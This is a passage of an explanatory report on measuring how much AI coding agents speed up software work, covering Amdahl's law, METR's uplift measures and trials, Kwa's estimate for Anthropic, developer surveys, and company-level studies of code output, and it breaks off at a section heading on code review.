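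People who quote the law often put coding at about 20% of the job. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses that figure and concludes that perfect, instant code would give only a 20% speedup. Removing 20% of the hours would actually leave room for 25% more work. The difference is small here but grows with the share of time spent coding, since removing half the hours doubles what someone can do. The article concedes that the 20% may leave out debugging. Adding another 20 points for debugging would raise the maximum speedup from 1.25 times to 1.67 times, though the article suggests that bugs in the AI's own code would cancel that gain.

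### The week before AI and the week after

Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and an agent makes her coding four times as fast. Her whole job becomes 1.6 times as fast if that half was measured before she started using the agent, and 2.5 times as fast if it was measured afterward.

In the first case, an eight-hour day used to contain four hours of coding and four of other work. The agent cuts the coding to one hour, so the same work takes five hours and the whole job gets done 1.6 times as fast (8/5).

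METR gives an example of the second case. A researcher who already has AI spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours. The whole day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so AI made it 2.5 times as fast.

Amdahl's law also gives 2.5 here if p is the share coding would have had without AI, which is 16 hours out of 20, or 80%. If only the share with AI, q, is known, the formula is (1 − q) + q × s, which again gives 2.5. The shares in the table above mostly describe work before agents, so Amdahl's law is the right formula for them. A coding share from a 2026 survey of agent users would need the second formula.

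Both numbers can be true of the same engineer. If she spent half her day coding before AI and still does, she could now do her old work 1.6 times as fast, and her current work would have taken her 2.5 times as long without AI. Neither number measures how much the value of her work has increased.

### Three measures of uplift

METR has named these quantities. Uplift on old tasks takes the tasks of a typical day before AI and compares how long they took then with how long they would take now. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks people choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth after they have rearranged their time.

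In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests that each take an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up writing documents. She still spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

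Her old tasks took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours and would have taken twelve before, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. For example, if her output is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, that value rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

The value is at least the lower figure because she could have scaled up her old mix. In eight hours she could now write 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, a third more of each than before. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so she must think that mix is at least as good. The value is at most the higher figure because she could have produced a smaller version of her new mix before AI. In eight hours she could have written 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, two-thirds of what she produces now. She preferred four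 of each, so her new output is worth at most 1.5 times her old output.

This argument needs several assumptions, which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states along with a proof. AI must not make any task slower. Doubling every kind of output must double the total value. The engineer must also divide her time to produce the most value, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each task. But METR warns that people act on the speedup they perceive, and that they may use AI partly to learn it or try it out. If those effects are strong enough, the order can reverse.

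The gap between the bounds also widens as AI gets faster. In another of METR's examples, a pull request that took five hours takes one with AI. The same formula gives an uplift in value of 124%, between the uplifts of 67% on old tasks and 200% on new tasks.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares making every car cheaper with selling Cadillacs at the price of Toyotas. Someone who was content with a Toyota and now drives a Cadillac has gained something, but much less than the old price difference.

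Suppose an engineer at the booking company spends one hour of a 40-hour week having an agent build a dashboard of bookings by region, which would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Her week's work would then have taken 79 hours by hand, so her uplift on new tasks is nearly 2. But she would never have built the dashboard by hand, so it is presumably worth less to her than 40 hours of ordinary work, though more than the one hour she gave up for it. If the dashboard is merely nice to have, its value is probably near the bottom of that range.

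One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* had a similar experience. He began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Months of work now took minutes, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that he hadn't valued it much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that when people do none of a task while it is slow and a lot of it once it is fast, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

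Such tasks seem to be common. METR asked one staff member about eight AI-assisted pull requests, and the person said they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. Those three and a half accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. Gains in speed and value also differed in a survey by METR (2026), which the next section covers. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

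### How well code can replace other work

Where the value falls between METR's bounds depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match, but extra margarine is useful even when butter is scarce, because it can replace butter. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is zero for left and right shoes and infinite for perfect substitutes.

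Cunningham gives a formula for the uplift in value when ε stays constant, where p is the coding share before AI:

uplift = ((1 − p) + p × s^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

Economists call this a CES model, for constant elasticity of substitution. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, but it approaches s^p as ε approaches 1. That limit is the Cobb-Douglas model, in which people divide their time the same way as before. The table applies the formula to an engineer who used to code for half the week and now codes four times as fast.

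| ε | Coding share with AI | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Infinite | 100% | 4.0 |

Amdahl's law is the most pessimistic case. Every feature needs as much discussion and review as before, so the engineer has to spend most of the time she saves on that work. In the last row, she spends all her time coding. A company could work out which row it was in if it knew what share of their time its engineers spent coding before and after it adopted agents.

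Researchers disagree about the likely value of ε. Cunningham guesses that AI-assisted tasks are mostly substitutes for other work, because he uses AI for things like literature reviews and fact checks that he wouldn't otherwise spend time on. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate 0.25 from their data on GitHub developers, which is close to Amdahl's law. Both could be right, because Cunningham is thinking about how one person spends a day, while the 0.25 figure describes how AI's output combines with human effort at each stage between a line of code and a released program.

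### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Anthropic's 2026 figures can be used to test these models. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this count conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and the code not credited to Claude includes some that ordinary software generates automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experiments. The Claude Code team also reports roughly 90%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

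The 80% is a share of lines of code rather than hours, so it would be a mistake to use it as p in Amdahl's law and conclude that the maximum speedup is 5x.

Anthropic's other figure, the number of lines of code its engineers merge per day, is more informative. It was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The figure is also an average over everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

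Together, the two figures suggest that most of Claude's code is additional output rather than a replacement for code engineers would have written themselves. If the total is eight times what engineers merged in 2024 and at most a fifth of it came from elsewhere, the code from elsewhere is still up to 1.6 times the 2024 amount.

Under ordinary assumptions, Amdahl's law doesn't allow an eightfold increase in merged code. If coding was half the job and every line still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding would let an engineer merge only twice as much. If coding was 14% of the job, the limit would be 1.16 times as much. So each line at Anthropic must now come with much less discussion, review and planning than it used to. Code may have replaced other work, AI may have made the other work faster too, or many of the new lines may not matter much.

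### Kwa's estimate

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much the eightfold increase in code raises the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas model, in which output is the amount of code raised to the power p, times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − p. If AI doesn't help with the other work and people spend as long on it as before, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^p. If coding took up half the week before AI, p is 0.5 and output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

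The 50% is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. Kwa is very unsure of it but keeps it fixed throughout, and the result depends heavily on it. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.95 with Sonar's 32% and 1.34 with Microsoft's 14%. Any share below a third gives less than 2. AI researchers may well have spent more time on code than Microsoft's developers did, especially if debugging counts, but nobody has published the figure for Anthropic.

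The elasticity matters much less, as Kwa's results for several values of it show.

| ε | Implied coding speedup | Implied coding share with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become more than 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code. The extra code is then more useful, but each hour of coding has improved less, and these two effects nearly cancel.

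They cancel this closely partly by coincidence. Near ε = 1, changing the elasticity changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

p × (1 − p) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2) × (ε − 1)

where M is the increase in code. The middle bracket is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be close. Had code output only tripled, going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 would have lowered the estimate by 8%, from 1.73 to 1.59. With an eightfold increase, it raises the estimate by 3%.

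Kwa also uses the eightfold increase to rule out very low elasticities. At ε = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of the week. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, Kwa's formula gives a speedup of about 270-fold. Either their estimate doesn't apply to the way Anthropic's researchers spend their time, or many of the extra lines are worth less than the old ones.

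AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. To allow for this, Kwa tried a model in which, for example, a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code comes with only a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the original coding time went to low-stakes work. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

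### How the estimate could fall below 2

In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift drops below 2 if the real increase in code is less than fourfold, because 4^0.5 is 2. So the estimate fails if half of the new lines are padding or useless.

Agents tend to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers' pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure from that trial is 1.83. If Claude's code is wordier by that much, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold, and with the allowance for low-stakes code, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. Claude already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output reached 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, though the newer models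 weren't much wordier.

Some of the code may do something new but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The CES model already assumes that extra code is worth less and less, but it also assumes that people stop coding when another hour of it is worth less than an hour of something else. They may continue past that point if coding with an agent is fun.

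Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single number. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of about 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas model. Rush also doubts that the figures cover the right group of people.

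In April 2026 Anthropic gave a lower estimate, saying that AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was "well short of" a doubling. That pace also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers would make overall progress only 1.77 times as fast, so the two estimates can both be right.

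### What the simple law leaves out

Under Amdahl's law, everything except coding takes as long as before. For the Chicago repair, an agent would then save only an hour and a half of typing. In practice, it could also help search both programs for the fault, but someone would have to spend longer reading its code. The last column below uses invented but plausible figures for both effects.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours under Amdahl's law | Hours with other changes |
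|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding the cause | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Talking to other teams | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and tests | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading and reviewing the code | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Release and monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The repair is now 1.33 times as fast rather than 1.18. Without help finding the cause, the extra reading would have left it only 1.05 times as fast. Small gains outside coding matter at Anthropic too. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

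Review is harder to fit into the formula because the amount of review grows with the amount of code. Anthropic says code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and cites Amdahl's law as the explanation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

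But a company can shorten review by choosing to read less. Anthropic's employees build tools to monitor their agents instead of reading all the output. InfoQ reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This saves time, but the formula doesn't count the faults that a closer reading would have caught.

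The law also doesn't account for what people do with the time they save. In *The Middle Loop*, Vella points out that the engineers she and Blincoe surveyed didn't spend it on design, although many people had expected engineers to do so. If the people who fixed the Chicago emails used half of the two and a half hours they saved to supervise agents doing work that nobody needed, the repair would still be 1.33 times as fast, but they would produce only 1.14 times as much useful work in the same time.

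## Measured effects on individual developers

The formulas for uplift take a measured speedup as input, and measurements of individual developers range from a slowdown to a 13-fold gain. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them faster. A second trial later that year suggested a modest gain, but it did not include many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain. By 2026, the median technical worker in one survey reported being three times as fast, while Microsoft engineers who took up command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than expected. Most of these results can be compatible because they describe different work.

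### Experiments with coding assistants

The first experiments tested coding assistants, and most found substantial gains. Peng and colleagues had developers write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished about 56% faster. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Other field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests, as Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) note in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*.

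A simple web server is a small, self-contained exercise, and the models had probably seen many like it in training. Counting finished tasks or pull requests at work is more realistic, but the count can rise without anyone doing more. The engineer in the Chicago case could have doubled her count for the same repair by submitting the new date field and the change to the email as two pull requests.

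### The early-2025 trial

METR designed its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, to avoid both problems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks they wanted to do in open-source projects before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. This order kept them from redefining a task to suit the tool. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

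The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent. These models were among the best available between February and June 2025 but are now several generations old.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and METR corrected for that using the developers' own forecasts.

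Developers reported their own hours, which could have caused errors. But on the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by reported time. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The study had only 16 developers, so the exact figure is uncertain, and it is weak evidence about people who work on small or unfamiliar projects.

### Where the time went

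METR also watched recordings of 74 tasks, 84 hours in all, and labelled what the developer was doing about every ten seconds. Developers with AI coded and searched less, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. In a 71-minute task, that comes to about six minutes of reviewing and cleanup and three of waiting. They also spent time prompting and were idle somewhat more often.

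Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent much of their reviewing time on code they didn't use. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and solved it by hand. More than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept.

The developers' knowledge of their projects seems to explain part of the slowdown, since AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well. One developer said the model lacked the information that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that this was hard to explain to it. Another was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points, such as when someone saves a change) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. METR warns that its comparisons between kinds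 of task use small samples.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. If a task would have taken an hour without AI, they would have thought it took 48 minutes with AI when it actually took 71. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

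Although the developers misjudged how much AI helped overall, their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they expected the largest savings.

METR couldn't establish why developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. The mistake probably also contributed to the slowdown, since developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor.

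In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant could accept that AI had been a hindrance in February 2025, but found this "much much harder to believe" a few months later because the models had improved so much. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

### The second trial and who stayed out of it

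That kind of reluctance became a much bigger problem when METR (2026) repeated the experiment. The second trial began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Fifty-seven developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
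| All 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero effect. The new developers also worked on a more varied set of projects, some smaller and less mature, so their results aren't directly comparable with the first trial's.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

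Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them by 5%, to 1.9 hours each, and the other two to 12 minutes each. Her total time falls from 20 hours to 15.6, or by 22%. If she keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 5%.

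Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks that the coin flip assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI was too short, which again made AI look less useful.

Time savings are also hard to measure when an engineer works on one task while an agent does another. If she spends 40 minutes on her own task but counts them towards the agent's, the agent seems to have saved her much less time than it did. Several developers told METR that they found such hours hard to report.

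Not all the flaws bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers said they produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more or less documentation, so the two groups of tasks weren't quite alike. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

The data contain signs of larger gains on some tasks. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis could not include tasks that developers never submitted, and AI may have helped most on those.

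### What transcripts show

Because fewer people are now willing to work without AI, METR tried estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand.

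METR measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Someone who typed messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31 would have two periods counted, or 20 minutes. If the model estimated that the finished work would take two hours by hand, the time saving would be sixfold.

The seven people's averages ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running more agents may have caused the larger saving, or this person may have had more work that an agent could do alone.

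METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI helped. People use agents mainly where they expect them to work, and some of the tasks weren't worth doing by hand. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had been, all gave lower figures than the method did. If someone spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing, the method counts none of that time.

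### What developers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. Only 87 were software engineers, and the rest included academics, researchers, founders and managers. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how the value question was worded.

People evidently found value hard to estimate, because two questions that should have produced roughly matching answers didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

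Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is close to what developers in the early-2025 trial believed at the time, which was that their work took 20% less time, a speedup of 1.25. Their measured speedup was 0.84, meaning they were slower. The survey covered different people and asked about value, so its respondents may have been right, but the trial result is a reason for caution about all three estimates.

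METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them either more careful or too pessimistic.

Opinions are also more favourable than measurements in the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that explicitly examined AI assistants and productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Some questionnaires don't separate harm from no effect, since a developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean either.

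These percentages show only how often researchers found a gain, not how large it was. The review couldn't combine the sizes of the gains because the studies used 187 different measures of productivity, with a typical study using five.

### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Company records avoid some of these problems because they show who used an agent and what they merged. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI (a version of Copilot that runs in a terminal) in early January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without these tools, based on the output of engineers who used neither.

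The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate over nearly four months, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no significant effect, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false gains.

Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, including a chat and an agent, so the 24% is an estimate of what command-line agents added to older AI tools. The full effect of AI could be larger.

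But the engineers chose whether to adopt the new tools. If the people who adopted them in January were also starting busier projects, the estimate is too high. Pull requests also vary in size, so more of them doesn't necessarily mean more work was done. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their work.

They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. These figures are harder to interpret, because a week of planning meetings would involve little use of an agent and few pull requests even if the agent made no difference.

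Some of the extra output was new work. One engineer split a huge test project into five files, which they said they would never have attempted before. A company's software output may not grow as much as the number of pull requests per engineer. Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that gains in coding only partly carried through to firms' output. The next section covers this finding.

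Awan found that developers' coding effort in open-source projects stayed about the same after they began working with agents. This doesn't contradict the result from Microsoft, because effort and output are different measures.

### Whether a better model helps

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. The 19-day ban allowed a rare test of how much a stronger model adds for people who already use agents. Most of the model's users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

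Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, its users got 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests merged within a week, with an interval from 1.4 points fewer to 4.3 more. They also didn't slow down without it, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the ban, compared with 4.8 before the model came out.

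The merge rate had little room to rise, since about 93% of their pull requests were already merged within a week. In a sample, developers had merged 95% of their pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. If Fable 5 let people attempt harder tasks or write better code, the merge rate probably wouldn't show it. Three days was also a short time to learn what the new model could do.

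Hua also looked at several other model upgrades in 2026. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more, so a gain of several percent is still possible. Both analyses suggest that a jump in benchmark scores is a poor guide to how many more pull requests people will merge. They don't show that agents are useless, because neither compares AI with no AI.

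### Who gains most

Less experienced developers usually gain more from AI. Wittig and colleagues found this pattern in several studies. Some senior developers gained less than juniors and some didn't gain at all, but one study found that only experienced developers benefited. Gains also tended to shrink as tasks became more complex.

At Microsoft, mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests when they used the command-line tools three days a week, and junior engineers and senior managers had larger increases. Engineers in their first year at the company also had a large increase, but they were probably still settling in and might have sped up without the tools.

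The developers in METR's first trial had experience both in programming and with the codebase they were working on, which left AI little to add. A veteran programmer who has just joined a company doesn't yet know its codebase, and might gain a great deal from an agent that can navigate the code. One Microsoft engineer thought the tools suited senior people best, because they can split a job into small pieces and tell whether the result is right.

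Studies of public code can cover many more people, but researchers have trouble telling who uses AI. Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to detect AI-assisted code changes and track how AI use spread around the world. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a developer whose public work shows no trace of AI may still be using it, which makes any comparison between users and non-users less reliable.

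### Why the numbers need not conflict

The table sets out how each kind of evidence is likely to mislead.

| Evidence | Result with AI | What it measures | Likely bias | Effect on the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field experiments with assistants | 26% more tasks | Tasks completed at work | People may split work into smaller pieces | Too large |
| Trial in early 2025 | 19% more time | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | Developers knew their projects unusually well | Too small for people newer to their code |
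| Trial from August 2025 | 4% to 18% less time | Time on tasks chosen beforehand | Keen users and suitable tasks are missing | Too small |
| Agent transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times as fast | Time saved on tasks done with an agent | Tasks that suit agents, and generous estimates of time by hand | Too large |
| Survey in 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value | What people believe | Enthusiasts may reply more, and the questions are hard | Probably too large |
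| Microsoft's records | 24% more pull requests | Output of people who adopted the tools | Adopters chose themselves | Uncertain, perhaps too large |
| Ban on Fable 5 | 1.4 points more merged | Difference between two models | Nearly everything gets merged anyway | Too small |

These methods would give different answers even without any bias. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about the 26% gain with assistants and the 19% slowdown in the first trial. The first figure is based on the number of tasks finished, while the second is based on the time a fixed set of tasks took.

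Suppose an engineer at the booking company works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she spent 20 hours on ten pull requests, at two hours each, and 20 hours on other work. Six of the pull requests were fixes to code she knows well, and she still does those by hand. The other four were routine, and an agent cuts each of them to half an hour. She spends the six hours she saves on three dashboards, which take two hours each with the agent and would have taken ten by hand.

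| How someone measures her gain | Result |
|---|---|
| A trial from which she withholds the routine tasks | No change |
| A trial with all ten of her old pull requests | 30% less time |
| Number of pull requests | 30% more |
| Transcripts of her work with the agent | 4.75 times as fast |
| Her whole new week, compared with doing it by hand | 1.75 times as fast |

All five results are correct. The transcripts give the highest figure because they leave out her other work and count each dashboard as a full ten hours. She would now finish her old week's work in 34 hours, 1.18 times as fast as before. Under METR's assumptions, the value of her work rises by a factor of between 1.18 and 1.75.

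Differences in method can't explain the gap in the first trial, however, because the developers were judging the same tasks that METR had timed. They thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. When METR published its 2026 survey, it knew of no other study that had compared developers' estimates with an experiment on the same people. Nobody yet knows how much of the threefold speedup that people reported in 2026 comes from the same mistake.

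## Measured effects on companies' output and hiring

In a study of about 700 firms, the amount of code rose 44% after companies adopted coding agents, but the number of finished tasks rose only about 14%, and part of that smaller gain could be chance. An earlier version of the study, which drew headlines in October 2026, found no clear gain in finished work. Few companies seem to have dismissed engineers because agents now do their work. But employment of young people has fallen behind in jobs that AI can partly do, including programming.

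### Comparing early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, used records from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar meetings and task updates, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They could therefore follow work from the first lines of code to the finished product, which few studies of individual developers can do.

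A company's output may rise after it buys an agent just because the company is growing. So Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the invented booking company gets an agent in January and goes from finishing 100 tasks a month to finishing 115. A similar company that waits until October goes from 100 to 110 over the same period. Ten of the booking company's extra tasks are then counted as growth that would have happened anyway, and the other five as the effect of the agent.

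The comparison works only if the two companies would otherwise have grown equally fast. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which probably has little to do with growth. But a company with a big project coming up might hurry the approval.

The study measures adoption by firm rather than by engineer. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the date it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. If half of a firm's engineers never use the tool, a 60% gain among the others appears as a 30% gain for the firm. The measured change is also too small if some engineers already used AI through personal accounts.

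### How much more work companies finished

The researchers measured finished work in Jira, a program in which teams record each piece of work as an "issue". The Chicago repair would be one issue, counted as resolved once the code is in use. Larger projects, such as letting guests change their dates online, are "epics". In the August version, neither issues nor epics rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the researchers could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

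That version reached a wide audience on 12 October. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 firms. On the same day, Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* that human review was delaying AI-written code. Given the subject and date, this article was almost certainly also about Chen and Stratton's study.

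The headlines went out of date within weeks. Chen and Stratton updated the study on 14 November with data up to August 2026, as the software developer Woodruff describes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The table compares the two versions.

| Change after adoption | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more, not significant | 30% more | 44% more |
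| Commits | 9% more | 20% more | no figure |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | no significant change, above 12% ruled out | 13.7% more, borderline |

The new estimate for issues is above the top of the old version's range. The five extra months of data may explain this, since models improved and firms had longer to get used to them. But the new version also covers 655 firms instead of 718, so the change in sample could explain part of the difference. Even the newer data end before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

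The number of resolved issues is a rough measure of output. The booking company could resolve thirty more issues by fixing thirty cosmetic faults, or record fewer by putting more work into each. For the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time didn't change. That makes it less likely that issues got bigger or smaller, but an issue that takes as long can still matter less to customers.

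The November figures imply that each resolved issue now comes with about 27% more code than before. They also roughly fit the Cobb-Douglas model for individual engineers, in which output depends on the amount of code raised to the power of the coding share. In that model, 44% more code gives 5% more output with Microsoft's coding share of 14%, 12% more with Sonar's 32%, and 21% more with SAP's 53%. The measured increase of 13.7% is within that range but too uncertain to favour one definition of coding over another.

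### The queue for review

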